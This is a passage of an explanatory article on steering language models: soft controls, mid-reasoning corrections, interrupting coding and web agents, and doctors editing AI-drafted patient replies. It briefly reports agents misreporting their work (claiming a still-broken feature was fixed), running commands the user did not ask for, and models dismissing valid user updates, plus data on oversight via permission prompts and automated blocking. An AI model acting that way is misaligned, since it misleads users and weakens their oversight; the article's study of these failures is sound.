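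Suppose a clinic's announcement begins "We are" and the phrase is "in an enthusiastic tone". With made-up probabilities for three possible next words, the slider works like this:

| Next word | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleased | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| ready | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| thrilled | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The phrase quadruples the probability of "thrilled" and cuts the probabilities of the other two by a third. Each further step on the slider multiplies the odds of "thrilled" by six. The constraint is still soft, because "pleased" remains possible. The calculation also raises the probability of whatever the model associates with the phrase, whether or not the resulting sentence is true.

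The method requires no training, but the program needs the model's full list of probabilities and must make extra calculations for each slider. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B. In an automatic test, they compared the method with numerical instructions in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". Another language model judged the intensity of the style. One step up on a seven-point scale raised the intensity by 0.61 points with the method and by 0.32 with instructions. The test covered values of λ from −10 to 10, a much wider range than the slider offers.

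Their prototype also highlights the words that each control made more or less likely, suggests further preferences and keeps a map of earlier versions. Twelve people who used language models daily tried both the prototype and an ordinary chat window running the same model. They had 15 minutes with each to reproduce three versions of a text, an email or an explanation, by prompting alone. Each version had four target preferences, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Raters who did not know which system had produced a text gave it one point for each preference it met.

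The texts scored 3.61 out of 4 with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). Participants' impressions differed much more. On a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of control at 6.25 with Malleable Prompting and 4.08 with chat, and transparency at 6.17 and 3.08 respectively. They did not find it significantly easier to convey what they wanted with Malleable Prompting than with chat.

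One participant asked the chat model for a shorter text, hoping to halve the length, and complained that "it compressed to 20%". Sliders were also hard to use because people didn't know in advance what a setting would do. Another participant had to "test the maximum first" before the middle settings made sense. Eight of the 12 participants preferred ordinary prompting for simple, well-defined tasks.

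It is unclear how much of the gain came from changing the probabilities, because the prototype had several other features that the chat window lacked. Comparing the prototype with a version that had the same controls but only rewrote the prompt would isolate the effect. The raters scored style, format and content preferences but did not count factual errors.

### Was it the user or the model?

When steering fails, it helps to know whether the instruction was inadequate or the model didn't follow a good one. Better controls or clarifying questions may help with an inadequate instruction, while failure to follow a good one calls for a more obedient model or a hard constraint.

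Showing the instruction to other people is one way to find out whether the instruction or the model caused a poor result. In the image experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked judges whether each prompt better described the goal or the image that the model had made from it. Judges chose the goal for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts. In those cases, the participant had described the goal reasonably well and the model had drawn something else. The judges did not make this comparison for headlines, but the Gandolfini example contains both kinds of failure. The participant asked for a less scientific headline, which was a poor instruction for that goal, and the model followed it. When the participant then asked only for a name, the model dropped "Sopranos".

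Another way is to repair the instruction and run the model again. If a person leaves a number out of a math problem and the model answers correctly once a researcher adds it, the missing number probably caused the error. The researcher needs to run both versions several times because answers vary by chance. Blind rewrites, like those in the image experiment, show how much of an improvement comes from simply trying again.

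Enforcing required phrases guarantees that they appear in the text, so researchers can test whether omitted phrases keep users from getting what they want. They could show participants a goal headline, let them choose keywords, and generate one set of headlines with the keywords as a request and another that enforces them with grid beam search. If the model often omits requested keywords and the enforced headlines come closer to the goal, the omissions were part of the problem. If the keywords appear in both sets and the headlines still don't convey the goal headline's meaning, participants needed to specify more than keywords, such as who did what.

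## Sending a correction while a reasoning model is still working

The people who tried to reproduce a headline saw each finished result before they changed their instructions. Waiting for a finished result takes much longer with a reasoning model, which may work for several minutes before it answers. A user who notices a mistake in the request can stop the model and start again, but this discards its work so far. Some products now let the user send a correction while the model is working. The model then has to combine the new information with its reasoning about the original request.

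### Two places for the message

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. These steps, known as the reasoning trace or chain of thought, consist of ordinary tokens, and a special marker separates them from the answer. The probabilities for the answer are therefore

P(next token | request, reasoning, answer so far),

and a mistake in the reasoning can carry over into the answer. Long traces often contain checks, many of which begin with "Wait", and these may catch the mistake first.

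Suppose a user asks how many patients a clinic sees in four weeks if it sees 40 a day and opens five days a week. The model has written "5 × 4 = 20 days" when the user corrects the schedule to six days a week. The correct answer is now 24 × 40 = 960 instead of 800.

A program can insert this message into the unfinished reasoning, right after "20 days", and let the model continue from there. Or it can end the reasoning and add the message as a new user turn, as in an ordinary chat. The model then starts reasoning again with the old steps still in its input.

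In both cases, "20 days" stays in the text and the correction comes after it, whereas a corrected word in interactive translation replaces the mistake. The model therefore has to work out which of its earlier steps no longer hold. Experimental interfaces such as Hippo avoid this by letting people edit the reasoning itself.

### Steering in ChatGPT and the GPT-6 models

OpenAI announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT users could add information to a long-running request without restarting it. According to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* (2025), the user clicks "Update" in the sidebar and types the new details. OpenAI recommended this for GPT-5 Pro and for deep research, a mode that searches many sources and writes a report. Both are slow, and some users can send only a limited number of these requests.

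Later versions showed users a plan they could correct before the model wrote its answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that from 10 February 2026, people using deep research could edit the research plan before the search began and redirect the search midway. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on 5 March, first outlines its approach to longer and more complex requests, and users can add instructions while it is working, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. If the outline shows that the model has misread the request, the user can correct it at once.

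With the GPT-6 family, developers can build the same feature into their own applications. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes what happens when a user sends a message during a response:

1. The application sends the message to OpenAI's server, along with the ID of the response that the model is working on.
2. The server puts the message in a queue and confirms that it has done so. At this point the model has not yet acted on it.
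3. The server finishes the current output item, such as a message or a request to use a tool. It also finishes any work by OpenAI's own tools that is already running.
4. The original response ends, with a label showing that steering interrupted it.
5. The server automatically starts a new response that takes the user's message into account.

If the original response finishes before the server can interrupt it, the message can still lead to a new response. In the guide's example, a user asks for a plan for a task-tracking app and, while the model is working, adds that one developer must be able to finish the project in two weeks.

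Steering doesn't rewrite text that the application has already received, undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have started. If a system has already emailed patients the wrong opening date, a correction can at best lead to a second email. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still reasoning, so a user may read and believe a paragraph and then send a correction that makes it out of date.

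A correction also stays queued while the model waits for a tool result from the application or approval from the user. If the connection breaks, the correction may be lost, and OpenAI tells developers to check what happened before sending it again. Applications should show whether a correction is waiting, has reached the model or has failed, because users may otherwise rely on an answer that doesn't reflect it.

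OpenAI's developer interface does not support steering with GPT-5.6 or earlier models. ChatGPT offered steering with some of those models, so it presumably used another method.

### An experiment with interruptions

A product can deliver a correction without the model using it properly. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this by splitting each response into two stages:

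1. M(q) → r:X
2. M(q, r:X, i) → (r′X:, a′)

Here M is the model and q is the question. In stage 1, the program stops the model partway through its reasoning, and r:X is the part written up to point X. In stage 2, the program adds the interruption i, and the model writes the rest of its reasoning, r′X:, and an answer, a′. The score is the share of answers that match the correct answer a*, written

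A(X) = P(a′ = a* | X, i).

To choose the interruption points, the researchers first let the model finish each problem. They then cut its reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its full length. If the full reasoning had 10,000 tokens, the 30% cut would keep the first 3,000.

The mathematics problems came from the standard tests GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder competition problems) and AIME (the 2024 and 2025 papers of a difficult American competition). The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which all have open weights and at most 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Further tests included models of up to 120 billion parameters.

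Some interruptions told the model to answer immediately or to hurry. Others corrected the problem. To make these, the researchers altered a standard problem, then used the update to change it back. One altered problem asked for the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length. The answer is 22. The update made the two sides 8, allowed any whole number for the third, and asked for the largest perimeter. The answer then becomes 31, so a model that ignored the update would get the problem wrong.

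GPT-5 wrote most of the altered problems, and the researchers checked them all. To test whether the models had memorised answers, the researchers gave them the altered problems without any updates. Hardly any of the models' answers matched those of the original problems, so the models were probably solving the problems as written.

Without any further help, accuracy fell by up to 60% when the necessary information arrived late. The test was severe, at least in mathematics, because the instructions for altering those problems asked for at least four changes where possible. An update could therefore amount to a new problem and make most of the earlier work useless. Accuracy may fall less when a user corrects only one number.

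### Reasoning leakage, panic and self-doubt

Wu and colleagues found a typical failure for each kind of interruption. When the program ended the reasoning early and forced an answer, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which the researchers call reasoning leakage. On hard problems, this could make answers up to ten times as long as usual.

In one programming task, the model had to find which roads in a network were essential to the shortest route. When the user interrupted to ask for an immediate answer, the model wrote a program filled with comments, including "So I'm stuck again," in which it reasoned at length and tried one rule after another.

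Leakage can also produce two different answers in one response. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to work out the age of Caroline, who is "three times older" than Ben, who is "two times older" than Chris, aged 4. When forced to answer at once, it first gave the wrong answer, 12, then added a step-by-step explanation that ended with the correct one, 24.

Requests to hurry did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call panic. They counted a case as panic if the model used less than 1% of its remaining text allowance before stopping. The table shows how often this happened with GPT-OSS-20B.

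| Share of reasoning done when asked to hurry | Panic on AIME | Panic on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Panic was more common in the larger of the two models compared, occurring in 52.8% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 30.7% with GPT-OSS-20B.

One example concerns a lottery in which a player picks four numbers out of ten. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize, and one of those wins the grand prize. The task is to find the chance, as a fraction m/n, that a prize-winner has won the grand prize, and then give m + n. The chance is 1/115, so the answer is 116. GPT-OSS had done most of the work when it was told to hurry. It had already found the number 115 and was checking it. In its final answer it correctly wrote down 1/210 divided by 115/210, but gave the result as 1/105 and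 answered 106.

Corrections to the problem often led to what the researchers call self-doubt. The model questioned the update and continued with its old reasoning, even though it had standing instructions to expect updates and use them. In one programming problem, judges gave each band a score from 0 to y, and the update changed the lowest score to 1. The model noted that this contradicted the original statement and went back and forth between the two. The lowest score affects the number of possible results, which for three bands and a top score of 10 is 11³ = 1,331 if zero is allowed and 10³ = 1,000 if it isn't.

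Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to self-doubt, although GPT-OSS showed little of it. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' in 88% of the 50 cases they checked.

### Adding a phrase to make the model use the update

The doubt is understandable, because the program inserted the update into the model's own reasoning, where the model may also have written mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore added a few words in the model's voice before and after the update. The words before it announced an update from the user, and the words after it included "I have verified that the update is provided by the user" and introduced the revised reasoning.

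A correction sent while the model is reasoning works like a prefix in interactive translation. After "Here's my updated reasoning process", a continuation that uses the update is much more likely than one that disputes it.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, the phrase restored the main models' uninterrupted accuracy. On AIME and LiveCodeBench it only narrowed the gap, and Qwen3 remained especially fragile on programming tasks. Rewording the phrase made no significant difference. The smallest models gained less. Qwen3-1.7B stayed far below its normal accuracy even on school-level problems, while the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions handled those well.

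The researchers also tried sending the update as a new user turn, which is closer to what happens in a chat product. This worked better than inserting the update into the reasoning without the phrase, but slightly worse than inserting it with the phrase, partly because Qwen3 and Magistral often broke the expected format when a new turn interrupted them. Developers may therefore have to train their models to handle updates sent this way.

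Steering usually took less computation than starting again. If a user restarts a task after 90% of the reasoning, the total comes to about 190% of the normal amount. With the guiding phrase, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% on programming problems, however late the update came. On easy mathematics, steering saved computation without reducing accuracy. For a hard problem where the answer matters, restarting with a corrected request may still be better, despite the longer wait.

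Most of the models in these tests were small by the standards of late 2026. The experiment requires access to the model's reasoning, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to outside researchers. Wu and colleagues instead switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's built-in reasoning and asked it to write its reasoning as part of the answer. Leakage, panic and self-doubt all appeared, but the model performed far below its usual level this way, so the result is weak evidence about how it handles real interruptions.

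There were no human users either. A program sent a single update at a fixed point, and the update was always correct and necessary. Real users make mistakes, and the guiding phrase could make these worse because it describes the update as verified even if no one has checked it.

### When the inserted text is wrong

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how well models recover from bad text in their reasoning. They used nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's correct reasoning at the same five points as in the other study, changed the text at that point, and had the model continue from there eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

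The changes ranged from harmless to misleading. Some added a correct step written by another model or paraphrased the reasoning so far. Others inserted random characters, an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step, a false fact or the start of reasoning about a different topic.

One problem asks for a two-digit number N that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it, so 500 + N = 9N − 12 and N is 64. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying any two-digit number by 9. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation. It also dismissed a paragraph about slavery and the American Civil War as irrelevant to the problem.

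Most models recovered from changes to their reasoning almost every time. The smallest model did worst, and changes near the start of the reasoning did more damage than later ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after up to five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between one wrong step and the next.

Some of the steps meant to be wrong may have been correct, though. A language model wrote them, and the published example for the two-digit problem, in which the new number equals 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original, is correct. If many of the others were also correct, the results overstate how well models recover from real errors.

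Expressing doubt seems to help models recover from changes to their reasoning. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences questioned what came before. That share rose sharply after text was inserted and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed its hesitant wording, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

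To test the link, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. This helped most when the inserted text was about a different topic, raising the share of problems passed by about 20 percentage points at the earliest point. For wrong steps and false facts, the gain was about one point or less, perhaps because most models were already recovering from them.

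Recovery takes extra work. The next table shows the change in reasoning length from the model's original reasoning on the same problem.

| Change to the reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | +32% | +10% | +16% |
| False fact | +66% | +15% | +18% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +54% | +167% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | −62% | −44% |

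These results look much better than those for late updates, but a model that always sticks to the original question would do well in von Recum and colleagues' experiment and badly in Wu and colleagues'. Von Recum and colleagues inserted errors that the model could check against the question, while Wu and colleagues inserted true information that contradicted the question and that nothing else in the text could confirm.

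This may also explain why timing had opposite effects. Late in the reasoning, a model has already written most of a solution to the original question, which helps it recognise a false statement but makes it harder for the model to accept a real change.

How readily a model should reject corrections depends on how often the user is right. Suppose users send 100 corrections, of which 90 are right, and the model errs only by following a wrong correction or rejecting a right one. A model that follows all of them gives 90 correct answers. A model that follows half of the right ones and rejects all the wrong ones gives 45 + 10 = 55. If only 30 of the corrections are right, the first model gives 30 correct answers and the second gives 15 + 70 = 85.

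Neither experiment tested a user who sends a false correction. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, the bad text appeared as part of the model's own reasoning. A chat product labels a correction as a message from the user, which gives it more authority. A model that would reject a false fact in its own reasoning might therefore accept it from a user.

### Training and testing newer models

*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that alternate between reasoning and searching for information. The researchers found that an interrupted model may search for the right evidence but still answer the old question, an error they call answer-target anchoring. For example, a user might ask which team Louis Dunbar played for. The model finds that it was the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. A model that makes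 this error looks up the number of countries but then answers "Harlem Globetrotters".

To fix this, they trained models on interrupted searches. During training, a program sent the next question after the model had done a randomly chosen amount of work, and the model was rewarded if its final answer was right. If the model answered an earlier question too soon, the program deleted that answer but kept the evidence and reasoning. In a separate test, leaving finished answers in the text did more harm than leaving outdated reasoning.

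Some models also earned an extra reward for reasoning that moved towards the new request. A separate program measured how similar each piece of reasoning was to the conversation with and without the new question:

difference = similarity with the new question − similarity without it.

A positive difference raised the reward and a negative one lowered it. The table shows the share of final answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over four sets of questions. The comparison models were trained to search in the ordinary way, without interruptions.

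| Training and test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, questions sent one by one | 11.1% | 36.6% |
| Ordinary training, all questions sent at the start | 16.5% | 34.3% |
| Training with interruptions, questions sent one by one | 31.3% | 44.6% |
| The same with the extra reward | 39.6% | 45.1% |

Training with interruptions clearly helped, especially the weaker model, and it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary single questions. But the models with ordinary training did little better when they received all the questions at the start, and Qwen3 did slightly worse. Much of their difficulty therefore came from handling a chain of linked questions rather than from the interruption itself.

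The special training helped a 14-billion-parameter model less than it helped smaller models, since the larger model coped better without it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test of agents that carry out tasks on websites, reports that large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best when changes came late, while smaller and open-weight models did worse the later they came. Late corrections may therefore be less of a problem for the strongest current models than the results for small ones suggest.

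Voice models still handled interruptions poorly in April 2026. *EchoChain* (2026) tested models that can listen while they speak by interrupting them mid-answer, and none passed more than half of the 200 conversations. Many of the failures disappeared in a comparison without overlapping speech, so the interruption itself had caused them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a problem that is almost the reverse of answer-target anchoring. Earlier models sometimes treated a steering message as a new goal and dropped the original request or its limits. If a user set a budget for the app and later asked for a two-week schedule, such a model might produce the schedule without accounting for the budget.

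OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as able to take in new requirements without losing the broader task, but gives no test results. Until results are available, users can reduce the risk of the model losing earlier limits by repeating those that still apply, for example by asking for a plan that takes two weeks and stays within the original budget.

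## Interrupting and redirecting coding and web agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or clicking buttons on a web page. A wrong step can delete a file or order the wrong product, and correcting the agent's text afterwards does not undo that. Users can approve each action in advance, interrupt the agent with a message, or take over part of the work.

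### Three ways to step in

An agent works in a loop. The model writes an action as text, such as a command to delete a folder. A program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, then the model writes the next action. Each action therefore depends on the user's request, all the earlier actions and their results.

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the opening day on a clinic's website from Tuesday to Monday. If the program requires approval, it shows the user each command and runs it only with permission, so the user's "no" is a hard constraint. Of the three methods, only approval reliably stops a mistake before it does any damage, but the user has to read every command.

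If the agent starts changing old announcements as well, the user can interrupt and write "leave the archive alone". As with mid-turn steering, this message is a soft constraint, and it doesn't restore the announcements the agent has already changed. The user can also pause the agent, correct a page by hand and let the agent continue from there.

### How Claude Code users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could turn on full auto-approval. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds.

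| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic attributes this to a change of method. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that experienced users check less.

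The rise in interruptions counts against that second explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. Many interruptions also required some understanding of the work. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and 5% because the user wanted something different.

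But interruptions could rise even if people paid no more attention than before. Users who turn on auto-approval no longer see a prompt where they can refuse an action, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

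Users can also interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If turns also lengthened from five actions to 12 as people gained experience with Claude Code, interrupting 9% of turns instead of 5% would mean one interruption per 133 actions instead of one per 100.

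### How much did approval catch?

Giving up step-by-step approval matters less if users weren't reading the prompts anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that people get into the habit of clicking "yes" when prompts are frequent.

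Users pay more attention to plans. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a long series of commands, and a mistake in it affects everything that follows.

These results partly support Anthropic's interpretation, because the users who switched off step-by-step approval gave up a check that caught few mistakes. They don't show how closely those users watched the agent afterwards. To find out, researchers could plant mistakes in auto-approved sessions and count how many users interrupt in time.

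Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, starting 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

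Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943. The experiment planted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones auto mode would block.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees, in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that constant prompts don't make people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would like more independent tests, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

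### Half of all turns meet with an objection

Anthropic's figures leave out objections made after a turn has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counted objections both during and after turns in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The figures here come from the September version of the data, which is larger than the first release in April 2026.

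Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected after another 45.7%, for a total of about half. The objections were corrections, rejections such as "undo that", and reports that something didn't work. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another session, the agent reported fixing a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

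An objection doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake, because the "correction" category includes users who changed their minds. A language model sorted the messages, and it agreed with human judges on whether a message was an objection in only 79% of the cases they checked. The logs also leave out some failures, since developers who discard all of an agent's work never publish that session.

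SWE-chat offers another test of whether people check less as they delegate more. Sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code, often called vibe coding, grew from under 20% of all sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. But users' interruptions and objections stayed fairly steady over time, and were about as common in vibe coding as in other sessions.

Users can easily report a button that doesn't work, but they may still miss a security weakness, which may have no visible effect until someone exploits it. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together. Vibe coders also kept more of the agent's lines (65% compared with 56%), which Baumann and colleagues note could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

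### Why people step in

People using web agents step in for reasons besides correcting errors. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent they could pause and override. Ten of the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten.

Users sometimes intervened to correct mistakes. One agent picked a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, and others repeated the same useless action until the user stopped them. Users also took over when a page was too difficult for the agent, such as one with a drop-down menu or a captcha, a test meant to keep out automated programs. Some users stopped the agent before anything had gone wrong, especially if an earlier error had forced them to repeat the task.

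A fourth reason was that the agent's choice did not match the user's preferences. Sometimes the agent ignored a stated limit, such as shoes "under $100". In other cases the user had not stated the preference. Participants who asked for toothpaste, for instance, might think to specify a brand only after seeing the agent choose one. Users would still need to steer a more accurate agent in such cases, because the request left the choice open.

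Participants also differed in how often they intervened and what they did afterward. Some rarely intervened, some took over and finished the task themselves, some made a quick correction and handed the task back, and some switched back and forth throughout. Guo and colleagues sorted participants into these four groups with a clustering program, but the groups are tentative because there were only 20 participants.

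In longer projects, people mostly help by telling the agent something. For *Atria Dawn* (2026), Honglin Guo, Tao Gui and colleagues surveyed 56 people who had used agents to develop the language model of that name. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task and what had resolved it, describing 588 cases in all.

| What moved the work forward | Share of difficulties |
|---|---|
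| Person added context or clarified the request | 35.2% |
| Person diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| Person edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| Person took over | 0.7% |
| Other human help, such as arranging resources | 2.2% |
| Agent recovered by itself | 23.0% |
| Nothing; the difficulty remained | 1.0% |

Human help moved the work forward in 76% of cases, and people took over in only about four of the 588. Of the 354 drafts that needed substantial changes, the agent revised 75% after human feedback and a person edited 19% directly. This differs from post-editing a translation, where the person makes the changes. Taking over is probably more attractive on a web page, where it may require only a click, than in a research project, where it could mean hours of programming.

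These are recollections, and people may remember the problems they solved better than those an agent fixed on its own. The survey covered only the most serious difficulty in each task, where human help is most likely to matter. Participants described their own project, and "moved forward" does not mean the final result was correct.

### Does stepping in improve the result?

The figures so far show that people often step in, but not whether stepping in improves the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports at least one intervention in over half of its researchers' successful agent tasks from the previous six months, counting only tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. To interpret this, we need the same figure for failed tasks. If people had stepped in on 55% of the successful tasks and 80% of the failed ones, interventions would be a sign of failure.

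That could happen even if every intervention helped, because people step in when things are going badly. Similarly, among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that the interventions had been useless.

Differences between users provide a little more evidence. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, novices reached a verified success in 4% of the sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, and experts in 15%, after adjusting for the type and value of the work. A success counted as verified if there was evidence for it, such as passing tests. Experts may therefore be better at getting an agent back on track. But Claude judged users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether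 the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

*When Users Change Their Mind* runs a stronger test by comparing the same tasks with and without an intervention. It uses simulated users and 165 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, including an online shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an incomplete or misleading version of each request and a message correcting it. A program sent that message once the agent had taken 60% as many steps as it took in an uninterrupted run.

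The messages made three types of change. An addition supplied a missing detail, a revision corrected a wrong one, and a retraction removed an unnecessary condition. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent achieved what the user finally wanted.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5, no message | Claude Opus 4.5, with message | Mistral Large 3, no message | Mistral Large 3, with message |
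|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

The messages clearly helped, and they helped the stronger model much more. Revisions helped most because an agent that followed the original, mistaken request almost always failed. Retractions helped less, presumably because an answer that meets an unnecessary condition can still be right.

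A few retractions did harm. Opus completed 50 tasks without a retraction. With one, it failed six of those but completed 41 that it had otherwise failed. The retractions fixed 36% of the failures (d = 0.36 in the earlier error formula) and spoiled 12% of the successes (f = 0.12). Some of these changes may be due to chance.

This is evidence that a correct and necessary message improves the result, but it doesn't show that real users' interventions do, because the researchers checked that every message was needed to solve the task. Real users sometimes interrupt needlessly or get a fact wrong. The table also lacks a third condition in which the agent receives the complete request at the start, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the task. The models date from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

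### Why earlier actions are hard to undo

The agents' success rose quickly over their first ten or so actions after the message and then levelled off. One reason for the remaining failures is that the website still reflects the old request.

In one task, the agent had to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It had already entered a starting point and requested a route when the user added that the journey should start at Randyland, a local art museum. In the failed run, the agent received the update but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and recalculated the routes before answering.

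When a user redirects an agent, it must revise its reasoning, find and reverse the changes its earlier steps made outside its text, and redo everything that depended on them. If it has renamed a field in 12 files and the user wants the old name back, restoring only 11 can leave the program broken.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer interface are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. For the rest, the hard part is finding every change that needs to be undone. The benchmark may understate this problem, because its messages never invalidated the agent's earlier work. If a user decided halfway through that the agent should have edited a different website, the agent would have much more to undo.

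## Doctors editing AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors who edit AI-drafted replies to patients are doing ordinary post-editing, since the model finishes its text before they edit it. They can't test a reply the way a developer can often find a coding agent's mistake by running the program, and a mistake may only become obvious when the patient gets worse. Researchers can plant errors in the drafts and count how many the doctors remove.

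### From the patient's message to the reply

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can write to their doctors (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Office visits also rose, so the messages added to the usual work.

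Drafting tools are meant to reduce this load:

1. A patient sends a message, for example about a side effect.
2. A program passes the message to a language model, sometimes with information from the patient's record.
3. The model's draft appears below the message in the clinician's inbox.
4. The clinician sends the draft, edits it first, or ignores it and writes a new reply.

The clinician has full control over the text, but an error in the draft reaches the patient unless the clinician notices it.

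### Four planted errors

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published an experiment on how well doctors catch such errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

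- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately, according to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unedited. The other four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in place. Only one physician corrected all four errors, and on average the physicians missed two thirds of them.

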